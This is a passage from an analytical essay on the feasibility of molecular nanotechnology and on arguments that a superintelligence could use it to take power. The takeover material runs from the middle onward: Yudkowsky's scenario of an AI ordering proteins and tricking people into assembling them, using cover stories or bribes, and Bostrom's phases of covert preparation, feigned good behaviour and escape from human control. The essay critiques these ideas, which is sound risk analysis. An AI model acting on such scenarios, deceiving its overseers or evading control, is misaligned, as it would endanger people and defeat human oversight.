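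The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, but thought it would fail for very complex ones because it can't correct errors. If each part has a chance p of going into the wrong place, a product with n parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 90 per cent for a hundred parts, 37 per cent for a thousand and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. Making complex products therefore requires some way to reject or repair bad parts, which cells and factories have.

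On molecular manufacturing, the committee reported no specific error in Drexler's calculations. It accepted that scientists could model the tools and products on a computer and check whether a structure would be stable once it existed, but this doesn't show how to build it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best line of research couldn't be predicted either. It recommended funding experiments to test the abstract models.

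The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads into orbit. The comparison fits well because both proposals were consistent with known physics, but rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper and nobody has built a space elevator yet.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Nine years later, Open Philanthropy looked into the subject as a possible cause to fund. Its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes a "shallow investigation" based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The people it interviewed mostly found some form of it plausible. Britain's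 Royal Society had been more dismissive, finding nothing in scientific journals to suggest that molecular assemblers were possible and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. But its report gave the subject only two pages and mostly discussed free-moving assemblers, not factories.

The interviewees thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, because partial successes would come first. They made an exception for a secret government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but disagreed about how plausible that was. Their reasoning also would not apply to an AI that hid its work from people. Open Philanthropy still listed how much warning there would be as an open question.

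Few people were following molecular manufacturing. The United States was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no programme focused on this part of it. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

### Moving single atoms

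The most direct evidence comes from scanning probe microscopes, which can move atoms as well as detect them. This table lists the main steps towards building with strong bonds.

| Year | What the tip did | What drove the change | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel | Dragging weakly held atoms | 4 kelvin |
| 1999 | Bonded carbon monoxide to a single iron atom on silver | Electric current | 13 kelvin |
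| 2000 | Joined two carbon rings on copper | Electric current and pushing | 20 kelvin |
| 2003 | Removed one silicon atom from a silicon surface and filled a gap with another | Mechanical force alone | 78 kelvin |
| 2008 | Swapped tin atoms on the tip for silicon atoms in a surface | Mechanical force alone | Room temperature |
| 2017 | Bonded a hydrogen atom to a chosen silicon atom | Mechanical force | About 4 kelvin |

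The experiments from 2003 onwards are mechanosynthesis, and the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley raised did not prevent them. But every structure in the table is flat, and the reactions involve only a few kinds of atoms. Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that nobody had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom while controlling the path of every atom.

The work was also slow: IBM's researchers needed about 22 hours to place their 35 atoms, or 38 minutes for each, while Drexler's design assumes a million a second. The researchers weren't trying to be fast, and later groups automated the work. In 2016, researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging some 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. But automation doesn't solve what Moriarty considered the central problem, the tip. Its last few atoms determine which reaction happens, and researchers often don't know how those atoms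 are arranged and can't restore the arrangement when it changes. Moriarty thought that, on an optimistic view, people might build small three-dimensional particles atom by atom in about 30 years, and that advanced molecular manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then.

### Nine tools for building diamond

Freitas and Merkle tried to supply the list of reactions that Smalley had asked for. The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* describes the result, a set of nine molecular tools containing only carbon, hydrogen and germanium. One tool pulls a hydrogen atom off a surface, another adds one, and a third places a pair of carbon atoms. Several others serve as handles or add single carbon atoms.

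In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas described using quantum chemistry, which calculates a molecule's energy from the behaviour of its electrons, to study diamond-building reactions. The full study, published in 2008, covers 65 sequences with 328 reaction steps, and 354 unwanted side reactions. In its calculations, the nine tools could make and recharge one another from four simple feedstock gases, so the set has full chemical closure. The study does not include the machine that would hold and move the tools. Freitas and Merkle expected high reliability at 80 kelvin but only moderate reliability at room temperature.

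The study is a better answer to Smalley than anything in the 2003 letters, because other chemists can check each reaction. But calculations of this type are often wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts. At room temperature, a mistake that large in ΔE changes the predicted error rate by a factor of about 50 to 2,000. A reaction with a wide margin would still be reliable enough, but others might not be, and only experiments could show which.

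Moriarty set out to run those experiments. He had argued at length with Chris Phoenix about whether the proposals could work, and in 2008 a British research council gave his group about £1.7 million over five years to test diamond mechanosynthesis. The group did not publish a demonstration of the diamond-building reactions. Its clearest success was on silicon, where it used the force of a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms from one tilt to the other. By 2014 Moriarty considered silicon more promising than diamond, because large, flat surfaces with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. The group's failure to demonstrate the diamond reactions doesn't show that they are impossible, because it never got far enough to test them properly.

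Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration kept a list of unsolved technical problems and added Moriarty's and Jones's concerns to it. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the collaboration as an attempt to build an assembler directly. The Kurzweil Library article suggested that construction of microbivores, Freitas's artificial white blood cells, might begin by the 2020s, but by 2026 nobody was close to starting. *Nanofactory Roadmap*, by Freitas and Merkle, lists reports dated 2008 to 2010 and 2025, but these are research proposals and technology surveys, not accounts of things the two had built.

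The most relevant recent experiment addresses Moriarty's problem with the tip. In 2025, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported fixing specially made molecules to a flat silicon surface and using them to image the tip, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so that they could see the atoms at its end. The molecules also repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the tip, using a carbon group much like the one in Freitas and Merkle's hydrogen-removing tool, which had existed only in calculations. A factory would need many other types of reaction, and the next step, placing carbon atoms, is harder.

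### Writing on silicon

Hydrogen lithography is the most useful technology to come out of this work so far. Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed it in the 1990s. Researchers cover a flat silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen, then use a current from a sharp tip to knock off chosen atoms. Other chemicals can react only at the bare spots, so the remaining hydrogen works as a stencil. The pattern survives at room temperature.

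In 2003, an Australian group used the stencil to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, and in 2012 it made a transistor from one such atom. In 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of this research, reported an 11-qubit processor that stores quantum information in nine phosphorus atoms and two electrons. Researchers at the University of Alberta learned to correct errors in the method by putting hydrogen back where they had removed it by mistake. The National Research Council considered error correction necessary for making any complex product.

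The machine in these experiments determines where the reaction happens, but the chemistry then proceeds by itself, and the result is a pattern on or just below a surface. In 2006 the committee estimated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, but the factories would still be making chips rather than copies of themselves.

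Governments have funded this kind of research more readily than work on nanofactories. In the late 2010s, the United States Department of Energy had a programme explicitly for atomically precise manufacturing. It supported faster probe machines at Zyvex Labs, a successor to the company that had employed Freitas and Merkle. In 2022 Zyvex began selling a system that writes lines 0.77 nanometres wide. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) described the field as still in its early stages, with applications mostly in specialised areas and no unified discipline.

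### Machines made of folded DNA

Drexler and Jones both preferred to start with soft machines in water, and those have advanced faster. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology showed how to fold DNA into almost any flat shape. He mixed one long strand with about 200 short ones, each of which binds to two or more distant parts of the long strand and pulls them together. The strands assemble into the shape as the mixture cools, and a single test tube yields billions of copies.

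Others have since made DNA structures that move. In 2018 a group in Munich built an arm 25 nanometres long on a square platform 55 nanometres across. Electric fields switch the arm between positions within milliseconds, and it can carry molecules over tens of nanometres. It is a partial step towards the molecular printer that Drexler proposed in 2015. But the arm is far too floppy to select a single bond, and the fields that steer it move every arm in the sample the same way.

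DNA structures can also replicate in a limited sense. In 2017, researchers at New York University made small DNA rafts that served as templates for new pairs of rafts. Each cycle of heat and ultraviolet light roughly doubled the number of copies, producing more than 7 million in 24 cycles. The researchers supplied every raft ready-made and controlled every cycle, so the system had almost no closure and was much more like Penrose's wooden blocks than grey goo.

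In his exchange with Phoenix on Soft Machines, Moriarty argued that joining large self-assembled blocks is not molecular manufacturing in Drexler's sense. The blocks have fixed structures, and the machine controls only where each one goes. Chemists have come closer to Drexler's idea with much smaller devices. In 2017, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that holds another molecule next to one of two reactive sites. The chemists could make any of four products by choosing the order of positions. Smalley had denied that simple mechanical motion could steer chemistry precisely. Leigh's device steers it without an enzyme, though only for a few reactions and in a liquid.

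### How far proteins have come

Drexler's 1981 route began with designed proteins, and biologists have made more progress on this part than on any other. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure matched the design to about 0.12 nanometres. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 became able to predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences, the problem that Drexler had proposed to avoid. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

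AI then changed protein design as well. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, works much like programs that generate pictures. It starts with random positions for the links of a protein chain and adjusts them in many small steps until they form a plausible protein shape. Another program chooses amino acids that should fold into this shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold discards the candidates that probably won't. When the group made proteins meant to stick to five chosen targets, about one design in five worked. Earlier methods had often required thousands of attempts.

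Protein designers can also make simple machine parts. In 2022 Baker's group reported protein rings that assemble around protein axles and can sit at several angles, but only random thermal motion turned them. In 2025 the group reported designed enzymes that catalyze a multistep reaction. Smalley had insisted that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, and people can now design some enzymes from scratch. These enzymes still work in water, and none builds diamond or silicon.

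Drexler proposed going from designed proteins to protein machines, and then to a second generation of machines made of stronger materials. People can now design the proteins, but they have made only separate parts of the protein machines. No one has joined designed proteins into a programmable arm that uses tools, and work on the second generation has not begun. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out. Progress in protein design since then has not resolved this.

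### Possible, soon, or possible for a better designer

Arguments about nanotechnology often conflate the claims that it is physically possible, that people will have it soon, and that a far better designer could. Soft molecular machines are certainly possible, because every cell contains them. No critic has identified a physical law that forbids stiff machines in a vacuum, and the experiments on silicon show that some individual steps work. Moriarty, a sceptic, thought molecular manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. But no experiment comes near the speed and reliability that a nanofactory would need, so the case that a whole factory is possible rests on calculation.

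There is little evidence that people will build one soon. Thirty-six years after IBM's researchers spelled out their company's name in atoms, laboratories can place only some atoms on some surfaces. In 2015 Drexler thought that a well-funded, focused effort might succeed within a decade. Nobody made that effort, so his estimate remains untested. Moriarty's guess of thirty years or more fits the pace of the work so far.

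Slow human progress doesn't show that a far better designer would also be slow. If good designs were the main thing people lacked, a superintelligence might supply them. But people also lacked measurements, such as which atoms sit at the end of a tip and how a bare diamond surface rearranges. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and nobody has a comparable collection of mechanosynthetic reactions. An AI would have to calculate those reactions accurately enough to do without such a collection, or run the experiments itself.

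## Nanotechnology as a superintelligence's route to physical power, 2006 to 2014

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might get people to make a few molecules for it, then use those to develop molecular manufacturing before anyone understood what it was doing. This was an influential answer to sceptics who asked how a program without hands could threaten anyone, since people could ignore its designs or cut off its electricity. Bostrom took up the argument in 2014.

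### A fast mind with slow hands

This answer grew out of writing in the 1990s about the "singularity". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, gave this name to Good's intelligence explosion. In a 1993 essay, Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. In about two minutes of their time, he would have four years to devise advice that seemed helpful but also led to his release. Vinge thought a superior mind would be more than fast, since running a dog's mind faster would probably not give it human insight.

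Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* applied the same idea to computers, whose speed was doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research and ran on the computers they improved, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The endless series of doublings would take four years in total. But making a faster chip also takes factory time, which doesn't shrink when the researchers think faster. If each new generation of chips needed six months of factory work, doublings could never come more often than every six months, and a very fast mind would spend most of its time waiting for the factory.

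In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), Yudkowsky argued, as Drexler had in 1986, that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human.

He then asked readers to imagine humanity locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. People would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He thought an AI would do the same and seek what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on a large scale at its own speed. Molecular manufacturing suited this purpose because Drexler had designed arms that perform more than a million operations a second. Such machines could also copy themselves, using atoms as a ready supply of identical parts.

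### A week from proteins to nanotechnology

The draft became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where Yudkowsky (2008) described one fast route to molecular manufacturing. The route resembles Drexler's protein route of 1981, with an AI in place of the engineers. The AI designs proteins that fold into useful shapes, orders the material from commercial laboratories, and pays someone to combine what arrives or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that works in water and takes instructions from outside, much like the constructors in Merkle's broadcast architecture. This machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could solve the protein folding problem.

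The scenario depends on four separate claims: that the AI thinks very fast, that it can design molecular machines from theory, that it has access to suppliers, and that each generation of machines can build the next.

An AI thinking at a million times human speed would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, but deliveries and chemical reactions would take as long as before. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories promised to fill orders in 72 hours. Allowing one more day for delivery, the AI would have time for only one order in a week, and any later experiments would have to rely on what that order contained. Its proteins would therefore have to work almost at the first attempt.

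The one-week timeline depends mainly on the AI designing from theory, that is, predicting how molecules will behave without testing them. If each order takes four days and the AI needs a hundred rounds of trial and error, the project takes 400 days, and extra thought can shorten it only by reducing the number of rounds. The claim that an AI could design from theory later drew most of the objections from chemistry.

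AlphaFold 2 went a long way towards solving the protein folding problem in 2020, but six years later nobody had built a molecular factory. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that doesn't pursue plans, but it suggests that folding was a smaller part of the difficulty than his scenario implies. A protein machine also needs parts that move, grip and react in the right order. Most of the proteins that Baker's group designed with RFdiffusion failed, even though they only had to bind to a target.

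Access to suppliers was the most realistic part of the scenario, because laboratories already sold made-to-order biological molecules by post. It is also the easiest part to change, by requiring suppliers to check customers and their orders.

The claim that each generation of machines could build the next came from Drexler, who had not worked out the reactions for making them. Yudkowsky didn't supply them either. He assumed that a much better designer would find the reactions with so few experiments that several generations of machines could be built in the days left after the delivery.

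### One imaginable route as a lower bound

Yudkowsky meant the scenario as a lower bound on what a superior mind could do, not as a forecast. If a human can think of a one-week route from sending messages to controlling matter, he reasoned, a much better mind should do at least as well. He wrote that he had only thought the scenario up, that an AI with thousands of years to think might find something better, and that every added detail makes a story less probable.

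Drexler had also used his rod computer as a lower bound, but he had calculated how the rods would behave. Yudkowsky made calculations about the speed of thought but none about the chemistry. His plan sets a lower bound only if it would work, and nobody has shown that it would.

He also argued that an AI would not depend on a single plan. "If one path is blocked, you choose another", he wrote, and he compared this to an intruder who combines several weak flaws in a computer system to gain full control of it. This is a reasonable answer to a critic who finds one bad step. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 10 per cent chance of working. With ten independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. But routes to molecular manufacturing aren't independent if they all require the AI to design complicated molecular machines with hardly any experiments.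 If the chance that this is possible at all is 20 per cent, no number of routes that depend on it can raise the total above 20 per cent.

The chapter also makes a comparison with chess, where someone who plays a stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves but can predict that the opponent will win. This holds for games that start from equal positions, but a grandmaster left with only a king will lose to a competent beginner with a full set of pieces. The protein scenario was supposed to show that an AI with an internet connection starts with enough pieces, so the chess comparison can't replace it.

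Yudkowsky thought that an AI with molecular manufacturing would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange matter throughout the solar system as it chose. It would not have to hate people to kill them, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He distinguished this power from the motive to use it. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that people don't know how to give an AI goals that would make it spare them.

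His practical advice depends less on nanotechnology than the scenario does, because a designer can follow it without believing that anyone will ever build an assembler. He wanted designers to assume that their AI would have absolute power, much as a bridge engineer assumes a heavier load than the bridge will probably carry. He considered a design faulty if the AI would hurt people when given that power, even if the real AI turned out to be weak.

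Yudkowsky also preferred AI to come before nanotechnology, for much the same reasons as Bostrom. He shared Anissimov's fear that cheap computing would let someone create an AI by brute force. But if a superintelligence needs only a week to develop molecular manufacturing, as in his scenario, people who build the AI first have almost no time to correct its goals before it gains that power.

### Hanson on tools and factories

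The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, doubted that one AI could pull so far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008, using the word "foom" for the AI's sudden growth. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the best ones secret, and reveal itself only when it could dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was far ahead of his time, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands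 of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson discussed factories in a post of 2 December 2008, "Whither Manufacturing?". He recalled that in the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. Customers bought personal computers instead, because shared machines were troublesome to manage. Hanson thought that nanotechnology enthusiasts had generalized too much from this case. They pictured a refrigerator-sized machine in every home that would make anything its owner wanted, but he knew of no general law that production becomes more local.

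Large plants often have a cost advantage. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with the volume of its equipment and its cost with the surface area, so

cost ∝ output^(2/3)

A plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much, which halves the cost of each unit. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson thought the balance would depend on many such factors, including politics and patents. He also observed that manufacturers use much skilled labour and often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, so he doubted that fully automated manufacturing was feasible without full AI.

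His doubt about automation is a good objection to people who expected nanofactories soon, but it has little force against Yudkowsky, who assumed full AI from the start. The point about location matters more. In the comments, Hanson wrote that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories or pay bribes. He added that most laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside, so another order would not raise alarm.

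Hanson answered that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why it should, arguing that ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. This overstates what ribosomes do, since they make only proteins and multiply only inside a cell that supplies energy, raw materials and many other molecules. Molecular machinery can reproduce from simple ingredients, as cells do, but people have used yeast and bacteria in industry for generations, and neither has outproduced all other factories.

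Hanson was most troubled by the "extreme degree of intelligence postulated". A week-old machine whose only visible achievement was a small purchase would have to know enough to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He did not show that this was impossible, but he identified how much the scenario assumes before the machine receives any proteins.

### Would the gains stay in one place?

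A disagreement about history underlay the exchange about proteins. Hanson accepted that some great innovations had a single winner. The present form of life seems to have wiped out all others, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. But farming and industry spread much more widely. He thought this was mainly because information leaks more easily when people share standards and can copy each other. He expected the next great jump to be worldwide too, unless the barriers to sharing were more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

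Yudkowsky expected each AI's improvements to stay inside it, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one program could not take over what another had learned. He also thought Engelbart was a poor comparison for a self-improving AI. Better software had left the brains of Engelbart's team as they were, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be a better designer the next time. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing.

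So far, Hanson's view of sharing has held up better. Developers now routinely download trained models and adapt them, which is close to the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Several companies also have models of similar ability. Yudkowsky could answer that the decisive stage, in which an AI redesigns itself without human help, has not yet come. Cooperation between companies is also weak evidence about whether an AI would share its discoveries with its rivals.

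Neither of them could measure how much one improvement in intelligence helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the main subject of a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and presented it as a set of open questions. The size of this effect matters for nanotechnology because the protein scenario begins only after the AI has become far better than people at research. If returns diminish early, AI might reach that level slowly, at many companies at once, and with people watching.

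### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience and made them rely less on any one technology. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Drexler's "leading force" would have had such a lead, and Bostrom asked when an AI project, or the AI itself, might gain one.

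Bostrom's answer depended mostly on how fast the intelligence explosion would be. In past technological races, such as those to build an atomic bomb or launch a satellite, the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable, a useful advantage but not a decisive one. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64, and if it doubles every week, it is about 67 million. Bostrom therefore thought that a very fast explosion would probably produce one winner, and that a slow one would probably leave several competitors.

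The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many factors that restrain people would not apply to an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. An AI that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the odds were slightly better than even. Divided leaders and citizens with moral objections also restrain governments. But restraint is only part of the explanation, since in 1945 the United States had a handful of bombs and faced a huge army. A new weapon becomes decisive only when its owner can make enough of it, which is why self-replicating machines appeared so often in these arguments.

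*Superintelligence 8*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, sets out the four phases of Bostrom's takeover scenario:

1. Before the critical point, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of the work of its own improvement, which starts an intelligence explosion.
3. It prepares in secret, makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be well-behaved and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
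4. It carries out the plan openly.

Bostrom described the AI's abilities as "superpowers", including strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. This demanding definition makes the later phases easier to believe than the earlier ones. An AI that out-researches and out-plans all of humanity would be dangerous almost by definition, but it is harder to show that the second phase would produce such an AI before other people or AI systems caught up.

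Nanotechnology enters mainly in the fourth phase. Bostrom reproduced Yudkowsky's protein scenario and pointed out that designing the proteins and the later machines needs superhuman ability, but persuading a stranger on the internet to follow simple instructions doesn't. In another of his examples, hidden nanofactories around the world release weapons at the same moment. He also listed routes that require no new weapons, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hacking into existing weapons, but thought these might be slower than building machines that work at molecular speed.

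By Bostrom's own account, an AI could take power without nanotechnology, but probably not as quickly. Without molecular manufacturing, it would still depend on people to make its chips, maintain its buildings and run its power stations. In the terms used for replicators, its closure would be low, and attacking humanity would mean attacking its own suppliers. It would first have to gain control over enough people or build an automated industry that could replace them. That could take years of secret preparation instead of a week, with many more chances for someone to discover the plan or for rival systems to interfere.

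## Whether a superintelligence could design nanomachines without long experiment, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently capable AI with even a moderately fast link to the world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". His example updates the 2008 protein scenario, in which the AI orders proteins by email and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds stronger machines he called "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They may ride the jet stream around the world before hiding in people's blood and attacking on a timer.

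As in 2008, Yudkowsky offered this scenario as a lower bound, not a forecast. He chose nanotechnology because others, mainly Drexler and Freitas, had already analysed in detail what it could achieve at a minimum, and he thought that minimum was enough for his argument. Their analysis concerns finished machines, but the scenario requires an AI to design and build the first one with hardly any experiments.

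### Heat, materials, surfaces and motors

In April 2023 a LessWrong writer known as bhauth argued from chemistry that artificial machines would struggle to outdo living cells, raising objections about heat, scarce materials, surfaces and motors.

Human industry uses heat to smelt metal, fire ceramics and grow diamond. A very small machine can't do this because heat escapes from it too quickly. To keep a sphere of radius R hotter than the surrounding water by ΔT degrees takes a power of

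P = 4πkRΔT

where k, the thermal conductivity of water, is about 0.6 watts per metre per kelvin. For a sphere one micrometre across and 100 degrees hotter than its surroundings, this comes to 0.4 milliwatts, about two million times the maximum power of Freitas's microbivore. A machine of this size therefore can't contain a furnace. Drexler's alternative was mechanosynthesis, which uses force instead of heat to start a reaction, so the objection matters only if those reactions don't work.

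Scarcity is a problem for any replicator that needs metals. Plankton in large parts of the ocean, for example, grow slowly for lack of iron. Yudkowsky's machines avoid this problem by using only elements found in air. A cubic micrometre of diamond contains as much carbon as about 17 million times its volume of air, but carbon dioxide diffuses so fast over such short distances that a machine of that size could collect enough in about a second. Full sunlight on one face, used at 20 per cent efficiency, would supply enough energy in about ten minutes to extract the carbon, so neither carbon nor energy rules the machine out.

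Objections about surfaces and motors are harder to dismiss. As Drexler recognised, the machine has to take in raw materials while keeping its reactive tools sealed off from its surroundings. An electric motor that relies on charged surfaces needs similar protection in blood, where dissolved salts cancel the pull of a charge within about a nanometre. Bacteria avoid this problem because the motors that turn their flagella are driven by ions flowing in from the surrounding water. An artificial machine could have a dry interior instead, but an AI without a laboratory would then also have to get the shell, seals, pumps and filters right at the first attempt.

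### Ten months on diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, published in September 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reported that the publications the Nanofactory Collaboration listed, including about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all appeared to be theory or computation. The collaboration had planned to reach large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Only one experimental group, Moriarty's, had joined it.

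Moriarty told titotal that his group had spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images. When a microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can usually restore it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether a reaction had worked. The calculations about the best tools for building diamond did not include this obstacle, and titotal thought a theorist could easily miss such a problem.

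One of those calculations concerned a tool that presses a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and then pulls away. Attaching the pair releases about 3 electronvolts, so that step should go easily. Pulling the tool off takes about 5 electronvolts, and the atoms are more stable if they leave with the tool than if they stay on the surface. In simulations, a tool based on germanium left them in place only one time in five, and a silicon version never did. Two loaded tools that touched could also fuse. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, a result titotal found hard to believe. A laboratory experiment could show which simulation was right, but a designer working from theory alone would have to choose between them.

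Titotal guessed that this kind of nanofactory was at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Enthusiasts had been far too optimistic before. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

An AI that read Moriarty's account could avoid diamond from the start, but it would have less help with obstacles nobody has met yet. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, titotal said the article investigated one proposed method and was not a refutation of AI risk as a whole.

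### What holds a protein together

In response to titotal's article, Yudkowsky said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because when he said "diamondoid", people objected that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. The new phrase covers any material with a dense network of strong bonds. This makes his claim harder to refute, since a failure with diamond no longer counts against it. But chemists had worked out the diamond proposals in the most detail, and Yudkowsky did not specify chemical reactions for building anything else.

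The phrase started a second dispute, over what holds proteins together. For more than fifteen years, Yudkowsky had explained the weakness of living tissue by saying that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces rather than covalent bonds. He compared these forces, which are slight attractions between neighbouring molecules, to static cling. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal pointed out that this is false as stated. Covalent bonds join the atoms within each amino acid and link the amino acids into a chain. The chain then folds, and weaker effects keep it folded. The most important are usually hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to gather away from water. Some proteins also have covalent bridges between different parts of the chain.

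Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the folded shape, and that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams fastened with sticky tape have the strength of the tape. He was right that folds are fragile. Unfolding a typical protein takes only 21 to 63 kilojoules per mole, while breaking a single covalent bond takes several hundred. But he had named the wrong forces. "Covalently bonded bacteria" is also a poor name for a new kind of machine, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

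The strength of a bond is also a poor guide to the strength of an object. A reader of the post noted that bone is tougher than ordinary diamond, meaning that it absorbs more energy before breaking, which Yudkowsky said he had not expected. On the usual scale, natural diamond scores about 2 and bone scores 2 to 4, rising as high as 20 in places where small cracks deflect a larger one. Engineered diamond has reached nearly 27. A physicist in the same discussion thought that an ideal carbon composite would outperform the best biological materials by less than a factor of ten, a much smaller difference than that between covalent and van der Waals bonds. By that estimate, a machine made of such a material could still be dangerous, but it would not be a hundred times stronger than the best biological materials.

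Cells also benefit from weak bonds. An enzyme binds a molecule weakly, helps it react and lets it go, whereas a diamond-building tool has to form a strong bond with its cargo and then break it. titotal compared the tool's task to laying bricks with a hand glued to each one. An organic chemist who checked titotal's post added that a cell can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while a broken diamondoid part would have to be taken apart almost atom by atom. In Yudkowsky's favour, the chemist noted that some small catalysts do an enzyme's job without folding, and that making them stiffer can help as long as the stiff parts don't block the molecules they work on.

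### Materials that evolution never tried

Yudkowsky's reply to titotal addresses why organisms don't contain stiff machines if they would be so useful. It extends Drexler's 1981 answer that evolution can reach only designs that lie a series of small steps away. A wheel and a bearing are each useless without the other, and Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel. An enzyme system that made diamond might likewise need three new features at once. He also argued that a small change to a loosely folded protein often gives another protein that works, while few small changes to a strongly bonded structure give one that works. An engineer can make several changes together and so reach designs that evolution can't.

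This argument is less encouraging for someone who wants to design stiff machines without testing them. If few variants of a stiff structure work, a slightly wrong design will usually fail completely, whereas a slightly wrong protein may still partly work, and the designer can then improve it. But Drexler had pointed out that the shape of a finished diamondoid part is much easier to predict than a protein's. The main uncertainty is in the sequence of reactions needed to build the part.

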